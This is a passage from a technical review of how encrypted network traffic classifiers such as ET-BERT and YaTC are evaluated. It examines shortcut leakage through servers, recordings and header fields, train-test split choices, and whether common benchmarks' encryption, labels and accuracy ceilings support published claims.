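The low frozen scores for ET-BERT and NetMamba agree with the earlier re-test, but the comparison with simple methods does not. On whole flows, AlignTraffic beat the decision trees by 30.7 points of macro-F1, even though the trees could use the readable fields of the Server Hello. Its lead in accuracy was smaller, at 90.4% against 78.1%, and with a frozen encoder its accuracy was 67.1%, lower than the trees'.

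On single packets from the same dataset, the order is reversed, with the trees scoring 63.7%, ByteBERT 37.2% and AlignTraffic 25.0%. Most packets in a flow come after the Server Hello and contain little besides ciphertext, so they provide nothing useful to an encoder that relies on the opening of a connection. This part of the criticism by Zhao and colleagues holds for TLS-120 but not for ISCX-VPN, where AlignTraffic scored 83.4% on single packets and the trees scored 59.4%.

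AlignTraffic also did better than an existing commercial classifier on private data. After training in one region, it scored 88.7% in the Chinese city of Xi'an, against 84.0% for the commercial system, and 96.1% against 95.4% in Beijing. Other researchers cannot check these results because the data contain private traffic. The model is also large, with 396 million parameters, and takes more than three times as long as ET-BERT for each classification.

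It is still uncertain how much of the improvement comes from pre-training. When Liu and colleagues left out either the byte-prediction exercise or the matching of the two encoders, the fully retrained model lost 7 to 8 points of macro-F1 on CSTNET-TLS1.3, so the choice of exercises matters. But they do not report a run from random weights, the control that Zhao and colleagues used for ET-BERT. Without it, nobody can separate the benefit of pre-training from that of a better network. *NetCoFi* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports state-of-the-art results on six public datasets, including CSTNET-TLS1.3, for a model trained from scratch.

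## How addresses, servers and recording sessions reveal the class

A per-flow split removes the leak that Zhao and colleagues found, but separate flows can still share a client, a server or a recording, and in many datasets any one of these is enough to identify the class. Researchers can address this with a group-disjoint split, which keeps all flows that share a chosen property on the same side of the train-test split. The right property depends on how the traffic was collected, and choosing the wrong one can leave a score as inflated as before.

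### Recordings of a single application

In *The Split Protocol Decides the Result*, a preprint, Sharma, Saini and Behl split two public datasets into training and test sets in several ways, without changing the model or the code. One dataset, 5G Traffic, consists of 75 recordings from a commercial 5G network, each containing traffic from only one of 15 applications. The task is to sort flows into six kinds of service, such as live streaming and video conferencing. When they assigned flows at random, their neural network reached a macro-F1 of 0.992. When they kept all flows from each recording in the same set, it scored 0.567. AppScanner, a 2016 method that feeds summary statistics of packet sizes to a random forest, fell from 0.996 to 0.640, so the drop is not limited to neural networks.

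Both classifiers worked from packet sizes, directions and timing, without addresses, ports or recording names. The recordings must therefore differ in these measurements too, much as X-ray images can differ by hospital. This is plausible because each recording comes from one device on one connection during one stretch of time. To check, Sharma and colleagues froze their trained network and trained small classifiers to identify the recording from the network's embeddings. Their accuracy was 29 percentage points higher than that of always guessing the most common recording. Part of that margin must come from the applications themselves, since anything that identifies the application also narrows down the recording.

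They also tried to train the network to discard this information, by penalising embeddings from which a classifier could predict the recording. The margin stayed between 29 and 33 points as they varied the strength of the penalty from 0.01 to 2.0. On the backbone data described below, where the nuisance variable was the week of capture, the same check gave a margin near zero. This is not evidence that the penalty worked, because the raw traffic features did not reveal the week either, so there was nothing to remove.

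The fall from 0.992 to 0.567 overstates the effect of the recordings. Several applications have only one or two recordings, so splitting by recording can put all of an application's flows in either the training set or the test set. In one split, all flows from the game Roblox went into the test set, while the only training examples of its class, "metaverse", came from another app, Zepeto. Six of the 15 applications had no test flows. As Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, the score of 0.567 therefore combines performance on familiar applications in new recordings with performance on unfamiliar applications.

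The score also depends on the model. Gradient-boosted trees, the family that includes LightGBM, scored 0.849 on the same split using 13 summary statistics per flow. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to how the classes are defined, since they differ mainly in how much data they transfer. When they changed the task to naming the application, the trees' score fell to 0.604. So the stricter split lowers the scores, but 0.567 is not a reliable measure of how hard the task is.

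### Servers on a backbone network

The other dataset, CESNET-QUIC22, contains four weeks of QUIC traffic from a national research network. Sharma and colleagues sampled 201,600 flows from it, in equal numbers from 18 categories of service. There are no separate recordings of single applications here, so they treated each day as a recording. These are the average scores of their network over eight runs:

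| How they separated training and test data | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Flows at random | 0.781 |
| Different days | 0.780 |
| Earlier flows for training, later ones for testing | 0.781 |
| Different clients | 0.779 |
| Different servers | 0.588 |

The scores varied by about 0.006 between runs, so the first four splits are indistinguishable. Separating the clients made no difference, which surprised the researchers because a third of the 48,072 client addresses appear on more than one day, so the split by day had left many clients on both sides. Only testing on new servers mattered, and it lowered the score by 0.192.

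The network received no addresses here either, so flows to the same server must resemble each other in size and timing more than the category of service explains. Servers may differ, for instance, in the length of their certificates or in how they divide a response into packets. Some of the loss may also come from applications that run on only a few servers and so disappear from the training data, which would repeat the problem with Roblox.

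The unchanged score for later flows calls for caution, because Jerabek and colleagues saw accuracy decline from week to week on similar traffic. Sharma and colleagues checked for such a decline by training on the earliest 70% of the data and testing on the last six days, but they concede that this period is too short to show whether a classifier loses accuracy over time.

Keeping recordings apart matters for 5G Traffic but would not have helped with the backbone data. The datasets' class names and features don't reveal this difference, which comes from how the traffic was collected. The 5G Traffic group recorded applications one at a time, while the backbone group captured the mixed traffic of many people on a shared line.

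### Testing one identifier at a time

Sharma and colleagues propose a way to find the revealing property before training any model, which they call a single-identifier probe. It is a small decision tree that receives one identifier, such as the server address, and nothing else. If the tree predicts the class well on the test data, the split has left that identifier on both sides in a way that gives away the answer. Here is an invented dataset of eight flows:

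| Flow | Recording | Server | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | W | video |
| 2 | A | X | video |
| 3 | B | W | video |
| 4 | B | X | video |
| 5 | C | Y | chat |
| 6 | C | Z | chat |
| 7 | D | Y | chat |
| 8 | D | Z | chat |

Each probe labels a test flow by finding a training flow with the same recording or the same server. The outcome depends on the split:

| Split | Training flows | Test flows | Recording probe | Server probe |
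|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1, 4, 5, 8 | 2, 3, 6, 7 | 4 of 4 right | 4 of 4 right |
| Recordings apart | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 3, 4, 7, 8 | no match | 4 of 4 right |
| Servers apart | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 4 of 4 right | no match |
| Both apart | 1, 5 | 4, 8 | no match | no match |

Splitting the flows only by recording or only by server leaves the other shared between the training and test sets. A split that separates both is possible, but it discards half of the flows and might discard far more in a real dataset.

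On 5G Traffic with a random split, the probe that used only the server address scored 0.999, and the one that used only the recording scored 0.983. A classifier that had learned only which recording a flow came from would therefore have matched the results usually published for such data. On the backbone data, the probe that used only the server address scored about 0.77, whether the data were split at random by flow or by day.

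The proposed rule is to run a probe for every identifier under every candidate split and adopt the split under which all probes do no better than always guessing the most common class. If no split achieves this, the dataset cannot support the claim. The rule is sensible, but some of the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The recording probe on 5G Traffic fell to exactly 0.000 when recordings were kept apart, but it had to fail because no test recording occurs in the training data. This result confirms that the software split the data correctly, but it doesn't show whether the packet sizes still contain marks of the recording. The same applies to the server probe on the backbone data, which fell to 0.026 when servers were kept apart.

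The informative probes are those for identifiers that the split did not separate between training and test data. By this standard, the recommended split of 5G Traffic fails the paper's own rule. It separates recordings, but the server address alone still scored 0.765 and the destination port alone 0.598, compared with 0.567 for the neural network and 0.056 for always guessing the most common class. On the backbone data, the SNI still scored 0.791 when the split separated servers, which is less surprising because the dataset's publishers derived its labels from the SNI.

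A high probe score shows that identifier and class are correlated in the data, so any measurement that helps predict the identifier also helps predict the class. The score doesn't show that a model uses the identifier, and this network could not have, since it never received one.

The evidence for the larger claim, that each dataset has its own critical property, comes from two datasets. Sharma and colleagues prepared to test a third, the 2016 Tor dataset, but had not obtained the data. That dataset records the same activity at two points in the network. They also did not test ET-BERT or similar models, because the records they used contain no payload bytes.

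### Client machines in the older benchmarks

Yu and colleagues did test those models on the field's usual benchmarks. They varied only the number of packets per flow and the proportion of source addresses, from none to all, that appeared in both training and test data.

Going from no shared addresses to complete overlap raised accuracy by 33 points for a simple linear classifier and by 32 points for ET-BERT. With hardware addresses, frame numbers, IP addresses and ports masked before retraining, the same change added only about 8 points. Most of the gain therefore came from identifiers that the classifier could read directly. The remaining 8 points or so must come from something else that packets from one source have in common.

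The experiment also shows that masking fields and changing the split can remove the same shortcut. On CSTNET-TLS1.3, keeping all packets from each source address on the same side of the train-test split lowered the linear classifier's macro-F1 to 37.6%, even with every field visible. Masking fields as well changed little, because source addresses learned in training no longer appeared in the test set.

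For models that read the first five packets of a flow, Yu and colleagues compared a random split of flows with a stricter one that keeps all flows opened by the same machine, the initiator, on one side. The macro-F1 scores, in per cent, were:

| Model | ISCX-VPN, random flows | ISCX-VPN, initiators apart | USTC-TFC, random flows | USTC-TFC, initiators apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 50.2 | 18.9 | 97.8 | 74.1 |
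| YaTC | 78.3 | 23.2 | 99.1 | 75.2 |
| NetMamba | 72.6 | 23.6 | 98.7 | 75.4 |

Both splits keep flows whole, so a paper could describe either as free of the per-packet leak. On ISCX-VPN, YaTC's score fell by 55 points, and its lead over the linear classifier shrank from 28 points to 4. Most of the pre-trained model's apparent advantage therefore depended on being tested on machines that also appeared in its training data.

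These losses are hard to reconcile with the backbone data without considering how each dataset was produced. Separating 48,072 clients caused no loss, probably because each category of traffic came from many clients. In a laboratory, a few machines may produce all the traffic, and if each one ran particular applications, knowing the machine is almost enough to know the label. Separating the machines then also removes much of the variety within a class from the training data. The 55-point loss therefore reflects both a lost shortcut and a harder learning problem, and the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

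### Why altering a field only at test time misleads

Researchers often judge whether a model depends on a field by training it normally, blanking the field in the test data and measuring how far the score falls. The score can fall because the field's information is gone, because the input no longer resembles the training data, or both. A neural network multiplies the blanked bytes by weights tuned for real addresses, and the result can disturb how it processes the other bytes.

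Yu and colleagues separated these causes by adding a third condition, in which they blanked the field in both sets and retrained. Write F(a→b) for the macro-F1 after training on version a of the data and testing on version b, with R for real addresses and Z for addresses set to zero. Then

F(R→R) − F(R→Z) = [F(Z→Z) − F(R→Z)] + [F(R→R) − F(Z→Z)]

The left side is the usual test-only drop. The first bracket is what matched training recovers, and the second is the loss that remains. The scores, in per cent, were:

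| Model and dataset | Real addresses | Zeroed in the test data only | Zeroed in both | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YaTC, USTC-TFC | 99.4 | 88.4 | 99.5 | −0.1 |
| NetMamba, USTC-TFC | 99.4 | 86.4 | 99.4 | 0.0 |
| ET-BERT, CSTNET-TLS1.3 | 82.4 | 4.3 | 35.3 | 47.1 |

After matched training, YaTC and NetMamba did as well without addresses as with them, so the drops of 11 points for YaTC and 13 for NetMamba in the middle column don't measure how much addresses contributed to their scores. Giving each flow new random addresses instead of zeros produced the same pattern.

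ET-BERT recovered 31 points but still lost 47. The models were tested on different tasks, so the results don't show that ET-BERT relies on addresses and the other two don't. ET-BERT had to recognise one of 120 sites from a single packet, while YaTC and NetMamba had five packets and 20 classes. Yu and colleagues note that the zeroed input may suit ET-BERT's pre-trained weights badly, which would add to the loss. They also gave ET-BERT the IP addresses that Lin and colleagues had deleted, so the 47-point loss cannot explain the originally published score.

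A remaining loss of zero shows only that a model can do without the field, perhaps because it can use other fields instead, and those may be shortcuts too. YaTC scored 99.5% on USTC-TFC with no usable addresses, but 75.2% when the test flows came from new initiators. Blanking addresses therefore doesn't replace the need to keep training and test machines separate.

The same problem affects the experiment in which Zhao and colleagues randomised header numbers in ET-BERT's input. Performance fell by 78 points when the numbers were randomised only at test time, but by 45 points after retraining. Judging by the smaller drop, the test-only result overstates the contribution of those fields by more than 70%.

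Other claims of dependence also look less general on re-examination. *Bias in the Shadows*, by Wang and colleagues, cites earlier reports that pre-trained models classify mobile apps by their TCP timestamps. But in the paper's own tests, removing the timestamps from Android traffic sent through the Surfshark VPN lowered NetMamba's accuracy by only 0.3 points. Removing sequence and acknowledgement numbers lowered accuracy by 10.5 points for NetMamba but 1.4 for a decision tree given the same data. Dependence on a field is therefore specific to the combination of model and dataset.

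### Two systematic searches for shortcuts

BiasSeeker, presented by Wang and colleagues in *Bias in the Shadows*, looks for suspicious fields in a dataset without training a classifier. It ranks every packet field by adjusted mutual information with the class label, a measure of association that subtracts what chance alone would produce. Without this correction, a field with a different value in nearly every packet would seem highly informative. An expert then sorts the top fields into three groups. Addresses, ports and SNI can reveal the label directly; sequence numbers, acknowledgement numbers and timestamps start from arbitrary values; and fields such as the TCP window size (how much data a machine is ready to receive) reflect the state of the network. To test the last group, Wang and colleagues compared traffic from the same apps on a fast, stable connection and on a slow one that lost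 packets. The distribution of window sizes differed far more between the two connections than that of packet lengths, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 2.36 against 0.06. They applied the ranking to 19 datasets, and addresses and ports ranked near the top in all three kinds of task. Useful features are also strongly associated with the class, so the expert has to judge whether a high-ranking field is a shortcut. The ranking can also miss fields that reveal the class only in combination.

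The group that re-tested ET-BERT has tried to automate that decision in *ShortcutCatcher* (Zhao, Boffa and colleagues, 2026). Their program uses a large training set and a small, labelled verification set from the conditions in which the model is to work. It trains a model and lists the five header fields that most affect its predictions. It then removes each of the five in turn, retraining each time, and permanently drops the one whose removal most improves the score on the verification set. It repeats this with the remaining fields and keeps the version that scored best on the verification set. The final score comes from a third dataset that was not used in any earlier step. On VPN traffic, a random forest had a macro-F1 of 88.0% on a random split but 11.0% on later traffic, and the procedure raised the score on later traffic to 43.7%. In one test, four to ten verification samples per class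 were enough to find the main shortcuts, although the results varied considerably with so few samples.

The program also found a previously unreported flaw in two datasets of Android apps. The phones left their network hardware to calculate TCP checksums, so the recordings contained a provisional value that was the same in every packet of a flow. This value identified the flow, and because the collectors had recorded one app after another, ranges of values corresponded to particular apps.

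But Zhao and colleagues had helped to expose this by the way they prepared the verification data. To imitate a move to another network, they had replaced the addresses and shifted the timestamps in the verification and final datasets, then recalculated the checksums to match. The search can only reject fields that differ between the two datasets, and the researchers had chosen most of the differences themselves. They acknowledge this circularity, and also that removing one field at a time misses shortcuts that involve several fields. Sequence and acknowledgement numbers are a likely example.

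### Whether a server address is a shortcut

One objection to all of these stricter tests is that a server's address is real evidence. Every packet contains it, and a network operator has no reason to ignore it. If a video service always uses the same servers, traffic to those servers is video, and a classifier that labels it as video because of the address is right for a good reason.

The data support this objection where servers are stable. On the backbone network, a decision tree given only the server address scored 0.768 on days absent from training, so the addresses kept most of their predictive value over the month. In the ShortcutCatcher experiments on the 120 websites of CSTNET-TLS1.3, a random forest using all header fields scored 61.4% on its test set and 59.4% on later traffic with the real addresses. The search for shortcuts found no field whose removal improved that result. Wang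 and colleagues also argue against a blanket ban on such fields, because they can be useful in a controlled industrial network whose layout doesn't change.

In this situation, though, an operator has little need for a neural network and could keep a list of addresses instead. On the backbone data with days kept apart, the network that used sizes and timing scored 0.780, barely more than the tree with one column of addresses. Evidence from addresses may make a product more accurate, but it cannot support a paper's claim that a model recognises applications by their behaviour or finds patterns in ciphertext. Anyone who makes such a claim has to show that the model does better than the list.

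Even when sites keep the same addresses, shared hosting limits how well an address identifies a site. Suppose one address serves a shop, a newspaper and a school, which receive 60%, 30% and 10% of its connections. The best guess from the address alone is always the shop, which is wrong 40% of the time. Large delivery networks make the problem worse because they host content for many customers on the same machines. A classifier would be most useful here if it could tell apart sites at the same address, and a benchmark could test this by comparing only flows to one server. An ordinary score mixes these hard cases with the many in which the address alone is enough to identify the site.

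Services also change addresses. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the addresses in the later traffic from the 120 sites and shifted its timestamps, the random forest's score dropped from 59.4% to 9.5%. They changed only the test data, so part of the drop comes from unfamiliar input. After the program removed the harmful fields and retrained the model, the score was 20.5%, which is a fairer estimate of how well the other header fields classify single packets. Both lower scores come from simulated changes. A real service might change only some of its addresses, and an operator who notices can collect new labels.

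Sharma and colleagues trained their model on one of their two datasets and tested it on the other, using the three classes that both contain. Trained on the backbone traffic, it scored 0.246 on 5G Traffic, no better than a trivial rule. With five labelled flows per class from the new network, it reached 0.676 without retraining the encoder. In the opposite direction, the same number of labels raised the score only from 0.286 to 0.416. These are single runs and were not compared with a simple method, but they suggest that a few labelled flows can make a classifier useful again after the network changes.

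The case against using addresses to classify traffic is strongest when an attacker chooses them. Nguyen-Huu, Phan and Nguyen-An (2026), in *Multi-View Fusion for Encrypted C2 Detection*, studied Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for testing defences that criminals also use to control infected computers. They gathered 17,577 TLS flows from 62 recordings of real incidents and labelled a flow as malicious if its destination was on a published list of the attackers' addresses. Checking addresses against that list would therefore match every label, but it would not help detect the next attacker, who rents a different server.

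The dataset is also effectively smaller than it appears. Malicious flows make up 55.1% of the total but go to only 6.7% of the 1,216 destination addresses. More than half of the data therefore involves only about 80 servers, and flows to the same server are hardly independent examples.

Removing the address did not remove the server's identity. One feature was a fingerprint of the server's reply in the TLS handshake, which summarises the settings the server selects. Many of the roughly 125 fingerprints occurred in only one attack campaign. Nguyen-Huu and colleagues tested several random forests without splitting any recording between the training and test data. The forest restricted to handshake features gave the fingerprint more weight than any other feature, but had the lowest F1 of the forests, at 0.762. Labelling all traffic malicious would score 0.711. They then deliberately introduced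 an error by replacing each fingerprint with its frequency in the entire dataset, including the test recordings. This raised F1 by 0.28, because some fingerprints appear almost exclusively in malicious traffic.

Some of these features are much easier for an attacker to change than others. An attacker can alter the handshake fingerprint within minutes by editing a configuration file, and can get a trustworthy-looking certificate for free. Disguising packet sizes and timing is also possible, but it makes the connection slower or less stable. Nguyen-Huu and colleagues simulated both kinds of disguise by giving malicious test flows the feature values of harmless ones. When they disguised the handshake and the traffic pattern together, every model scored below 0.711. This is a worst case, because the simulation assumes perfect imitation. They altered only the test data, which is appropriate here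 because a real attacker also adapts after the defender has trained the model.

Whether an address is a shortcut depends on the classifier's stated use, and so does the right test. A provider sorting next week's traffic on its own network can use addresses and should test on later data from that network. A classifier said to recognise an application wherever it runs must be tested on servers absent from its training data. A malware classifier must be tested on whole campaigns absent from training, and the test must make some allowance for what the attacker can easily change.

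## Whether the benchmarks measure the task they name

A stricter split cannot fix a dataset whose traffic is mostly unencrypted, or whose labels record something other than the application. These are questions of benchmark validity, the degree to which a benchmark score supports the claim researchers make from it.

### What makes a benchmark valid

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) describes a benchmark as a dataset and a metric that a research community uses to compare methods and treats as representing a task or ability. Whether the dataset does represent that ability is a question of construct validity, a term from psychological testing. Raji and colleagues mainly criticised benchmarks that researchers took as measures of general abilities, such as ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used to measure visual understanding.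 They argue that no finite dataset can represent an ability without clear limits, and that benchmarks should test specific tasks.

Bean and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models in *Measuring What Matters*, a review of 445 benchmarks by 29 experts. Only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests to compare models, and many lacked an agreed definition of what they measured. The review recommends defining the ability first, then building a task that measures it and little else, and checking whether test items were in the training data.

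Naming the application behind an encrypted flow is a specific task with a right answer, so it seems easy to benchmark. But a benchmark can still fail to measure this task if its traffic isn't encrypted, if its labels don't name the application, or if a higher score doesn't indicate a better classifier.

### How much of the traffic is encrypted

Wickramasinghe and colleagues counted the encrypted sessions (their term for two-way flows) in the field's most common public datasets:

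| Dataset | Unencrypted sessions (%) |
|---|---|
| ISCX-VPN | 98.9 |
| USTC-TFC | 94.7 |
| ISCX-Tor | 89.3 |
| Cross-Platform (mobile apps) | 69.7 |
| CSTNET-TLS1.3 | 0 |

For comparison, they cite Google's figure that more than 93% of the pages loaded in Chrome in October 2024 used encryption.

Results this high are a reason to check the method. A script opened each recording with Tshark, a program for analysing packets, and searched every session for an encryption protocol. If it found none, it counted the session as unencrypted. The paper names TLS for TCP sessions, and QUIC or DTLS (a version of TLS for connections without TCP) for the rest. Its description of the script does not mention SSH, which encrypts remote logins and file transfers, or OpenVPN, a common VPN protocol, but it introduces the list with "such as", so the script may have recognised others.

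ISCX-VPN does contain SSH traffic. *Beyond Measurement Metrics* (Cherepanov, Sessler and colleagues, 2026) lists SCP and SFTP among the dataset's applications, and both transfer files over SSH. But they account for only 170 of the 17,185 flows counted, about 1%, so missing them would hardly change the result. Skype could matter more, because it accounts for 27% of those flows and at the time used its own encryption for calls, which a search for TLS would not find.

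Huang and Yang (2026), in *Where Do Flow Labels Come From?*, took the opposite approach and looked for readable protocols, which they found in 282,111 of the 310,242 flows in ISCX-VPN (90.9%). This figure is safer because it does not treat unrecognised traffic as unencrypted. The first count may therefore be several points too high, but the great majority of flows in the dataset are readable by either method.

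Neither count shows how much of the data is readable, since a flow of one packet counts as much as a flow of 10,000. According to Cherepanov and colleagues, one of the two most common destination ports in ISCX-VPN is 5355, which computers use to look up device names on the local network, and such a lookup takes only a packet or two. File transfers over TLS make up 3% of the flows in their list but 22% of the packets. For a model that classifies single packets, the share of encrypted packets matters more than the share of encrypted flows, but neither Wickramasinghe and colleagues nor Huang and Yang report it.

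The share in any one experiment also depends on what the researchers removed beforehand. Jerabek and colleagues used a version of ISCX-VPN that another group had cleaned of broadcasts and other noise, which left about 10,500 flows. They report that most studies still use the unfiltered release. Researchers who do filter the data don't always say so. Huang and Yang found undeclared filtering in papers on nine of the 14 benchmark entries they audited.

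### Testing the ciphertext on its own

ISCX-VPN and USTC-TFC contain so much readable traffic that a model that classifies their payloads accurately may be relying on the readable content. To test the ciphertext itself, Wickramasinghe and colleagues used two fully encrypted datasets, CSTNET-TLS1.3 and their own CipherSpectrum, which has 120,000 sessions from 40 web domains, divided equally among the three main TLS 1.3 ciphers. They ran 348 experiments with ET-BERT and YaTC on ten classes from each dataset, hiding or replacing different parts of the input. They retrained the model each time so that the test data would resemble the training data.

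These are average accuracies, in per cent, over both datasets and six ways of cutting the traffic into samples. Addresses and ports were random or absent throughout.

| Input | ET-BERT | YaTC |
|---|---|---|
| Headers and payload | 63 | 60 |
| Headers only | 63 | 57 |
| Ciphertext only | 12 | 30 |
| Random bytes in place of the ciphertext | 12 | 30 |
| One repeated byte in place of the ciphertext | 12 | 39 |

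Guessing among ten equally common classes gives 10%, so ET-BERT learned almost nothing from the ciphertext. Replacing the ciphertext with random bytes did not change either model's average. If the ciphers left patterns that a model could use, the replacement would have destroyed them and lowered the score.

YaTC's 30% accuracy came from payload length. Its input format keeps the boundaries between packets, which show where each payload ends. Accuracy rose to 39% when a repeated byte made those boundaries clearer, then fell to 35% when the researchers cut the input by a quarter and to 31% when they cut it by half.

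Wickramasinghe and colleagues kept the original splits of both models, so some test samples came from the same flows as training samples. This overlap could have inflated the scores from headers, but it strengthens the ciphertext result, because even the overlap did not help there. The experiments cover only two models and modern ciphers, so they cannot rule out that a model finds patterns in RC4 or 3DES, which the older datasets also contain. They do contradict Lin and colleagues' claim that ET-BERT finds patterns in TLS 1.3 ciphertext, because they used the same model and dataset.

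Cherepanov and colleagues trained a convolutional neural network on the first 600 bytes of each packet in ISCX-VPN. It still reached 91.1% accuracy when retrained with addresses, ports, sequence numbers and acknowledgement numbers masked. When they examined which bytes influenced such classifiers, only the first bytes of the payload mattered consistently. They describe this payload as encrypted, but about nine in ten flows in the dataset carry a readable protocol, so the classifiers more likely relied on unencrypted text or a readable handshake.

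They also trained decision trees on only the two ports and the TCP sequence number, and got 93.3%. They explain this partly by the finding that 87% of the combinations of ports and protocol occur in only one application. But a client usually picks its own port at random for each connection, so most combinations identify a single flow, much as a sequence number does, and would occur in only one application even if ports had nothing to do with the application.

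### What the labels record

A fully encrypted dataset can still test the wrong thing if its labels don't record what their names suggest. Huang and Yang traced the origin of the labels in 14 benchmark entries from 13 papers. In six entries, the labels are based on evidence about the individual connection, such as its SNI or a phone's log of which app opened it. In another six, the collectors recorded a period of activity and gave every flow in the recording the same label. The remaining two took their labels from an earlier dataset or a commercial inspection tool.

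ISCX-VPN and USTC-TFC are among the datasets that give every flow the label of the recording it came from. If a computer looks up a local printer while someone records Skype, the lookup is labeled as Skype. That label is correct for the recording, but the lookup has nothing to do with Skype.

Huang and Yang compared what the labels record with the tasks that later papers claim to perform on them. They counted each pairing of a dataset and a type of task as one case, for a total of 23. The claim matched the labels in six cases. In nine, it matched only for a larger unit, such as the whole recording. In the other eight, the papers claimed a different task from the one the labels support.

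CSTNET-TLS1.3 is one of the datasets whose labels don't match the task name. Its labels are server domains, taken from the SNI, but Lin and colleagues call the task application classification, and TrafficFormer calls it website fingerprinting. To see how far servers and websites differ, Huang and Yang recorded 888 automated visits to 31 sites, during which the browser contacted 119 server domains. Visits to each site reached between two and 37 of these domains, with a median of five, and 37 domains served more than one site. So a classifier could name every server correctly and still fail to identify which site the user had visited.

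A mismatch between benchmark and task is more dangerous when the claim concerns security. Huang and Yang found that Sieve's developers tested their malicious traffic detector using CipherSpectrum, which contains only ordinary web browsing, as an unknown class. Separating this traffic from the other classes shows that a detector can recognise unfamiliar traffic, but not that it can recognise unfamiliar attacks.

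The count of eight depends on debatable decisions. Two of the eight concern ISCX-VPN and a set of tasks derived from it, and treating these as one dataset gives seven of 21. Huang and Yang also class the ISCX-VPN labels as types of traffic, so any paper claiming to identify applications on it counts as a mismatch. But the collectors recorded named applications, and one could equally say that the application label is right for the whole recording. Huang and Yang also stopped sampling papers on a dataset once no new type of task appeared, so their figures show what kinds of claim papers make but give little information about how many papers make each one.

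### The highest score the labels allow

When every flow in a recording gets the same label, identical flows often end up with different labels. The local lookup from the Skype recording may look exactly like one from a Gmail recording. Such conflicts set the upper limit that Jerabek and colleagues calculated for ordinary accuracy. Huang and Yang calculate the limit for balanced accuracy, which is the average recall over all classes:

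BA_max = (1/|C|) Σₖ max_c (n_{k,c} / n_c)

Here |C| is the number of classes, n_c is the number of flows in class c, and n_{k,c} is the number of those flows in group k, where each group contains flows that look identical to the classifier. The formula takes the largest class share, n_{k,c}/n_c, in each group, adds these shares across groups, and divides by |C|.

Take an invented dataset with ten chat flows and four email flows:

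| Group of identical flows | Chat flows | Email flows | Share of all chat | Share of all email | Larger share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local name lookup | 4 | 3 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Long exchange | 6 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Short upload | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The larger shares add up to 1.60, and dividing by two classes gives a balanced accuracy ceiling of 0.80. A classifier can reach it only by labelling every lookup "email", although more of the lookups are chat. It then correctly labels all the email and 60% of the chat. Labelling every lookup "chat" would raise ordinary accuracy from 71% to 79% but lower balanced accuracy to 0.625. Removing the lookups would raise the ceiling to 1.

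Huang and Yang computed the ceiling for classifiers that see only the transport protocol, the number of packets, and the size and direction of the first 20 payloads:

| Benchmark | Evidence for the label | Classes | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSTNET-TLS1.3 | connection | 120 | 0.9995 |
| CipherSpectrum | connection | 41 | 0.998 |
| CESNET-QUIC22 | connection | 105 | 0.962 |
| NUDT MobileTraffic | connection | 348 | 0.919 |
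| MIRAGE-2019 | connection | 20 | 0.896 |
| USTC-TFC | recording | 20 | 0.759 |
| ISCX-VPN, type of traffic | recording | 6 | 0.611 |
| ISCX-VPN, application | recording | 16 | 0.560 |

The ceiling for benchmarks that label whole recordings ranges from 0.56 to 0.76, although this range comes from three tasks on only two datasets. Adding the time between packets raises the ISCX-VPN application ceiling only slightly, to 0.587.

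Jerabek and colleagues found a maximum accuracy of 98.9% for identifying applications in ISCX-VPN, so 56% is not a general limit on the task. They measured ordinary accuracy on the cleaned version, which has 10,500 flows, and their features included timing. Huang and Yang used all 310,242 flows. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of cleaning, but background traffic is the most plausible reason for much of the gap. Short flows also caused most of the conflicts in Huang and Yang's own recordings. When they labelled each connection with the site visited, 87% of the conflicting connections had at most four packets, and many were failed attempts to connect.

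The ceiling also depends on the classifier's inputs. Adding header fields, addresses and ports raises it to 0.959 for ISCX-VPN applications, and adding the first 64 payload bytes raises it further to 0.998. ET-BERT uses payload bytes, so the low ceiling does not contradict its published score. A high ceiling doesn't prove that a task is solvable either. Attaching a random number to each flow would raise the ceiling to 1 by making every flow distinguishable, but it wouldn't help classify new flows.

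Huang and Yang tested whether the labelling method itself causes conflicts by labelling the same 123,000 CipherSpectrum sessions twice, once by the site the browser was visiting and once by the domain in the session's own SNI. The two labels matched in sessions with the visited site itself. Of the 73,373 sessions with other servers, 11.4% had the same features as a differently labelled session when labelled by visited site, but only 0.5% did when labelled by SNI domain.

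This is good evidence that labelling by visit creates conflicts, since the traffic was identical. But the effect was small. The ceiling over all sessions was 0.973 with visited-site labels and 0.998 with SNI-domain labels. Labelling alone may therefore not explain the much larger gap between ISCX-VPN and CSTNET-TLS1.3, which also differ in their traffic and tasks.

Huang and Yang suggest using the ceiling to check published results. If a model scores above the ceiling for the input its developers describe, it must have used other information, or the data or metric must differ. They tried this on three ISCX-VPN evaluations, including one of a header-only model published in *Computer Networks* (2024) with a reported accuracy of 98.7%. The ceiling for that model's input was 46.4% on the full dataset, but 90.4% after Huang and Yang reconstructed the packets used in the original experiment. They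 attribute the remaining eight points to sequence and acknowledgement numbers under a per-packet split. Most of the apparent excess came from comparing different sets of data, so the check is only useful when a paper documents its data precisely.

Benchmarks that label each connection by its SNI avoid these conflicts but leave out much of the traffic. In Huang and Yang's recordings, only 25% of all connections, and 78% of those that carried any payload, had an SNI of their own. The rest were mostly name lookups and failed connection attempts, which these benchmarks discard but a real observer would see. When Huang and Yang gave a classifier information about the lookups and other connections within five seconds of a flow, its accuracy in naming the server domain rose from 44% to 65%. One likely reason is that the size of a lookup reveals the length of the name. A benchmark of isolated flows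 can therefore underestimate what an observer could learn.

Readers can't tell from any of the 14 entries how many flows existed before filtering, so they can't calculate how much each entry left out.

### Whether an inflated benchmark can still rank models

One defence of flawed benchmarks is that researchers mostly use them to decide which model is better. If a flaw raises every score by a similar amount, the ranking is still right.

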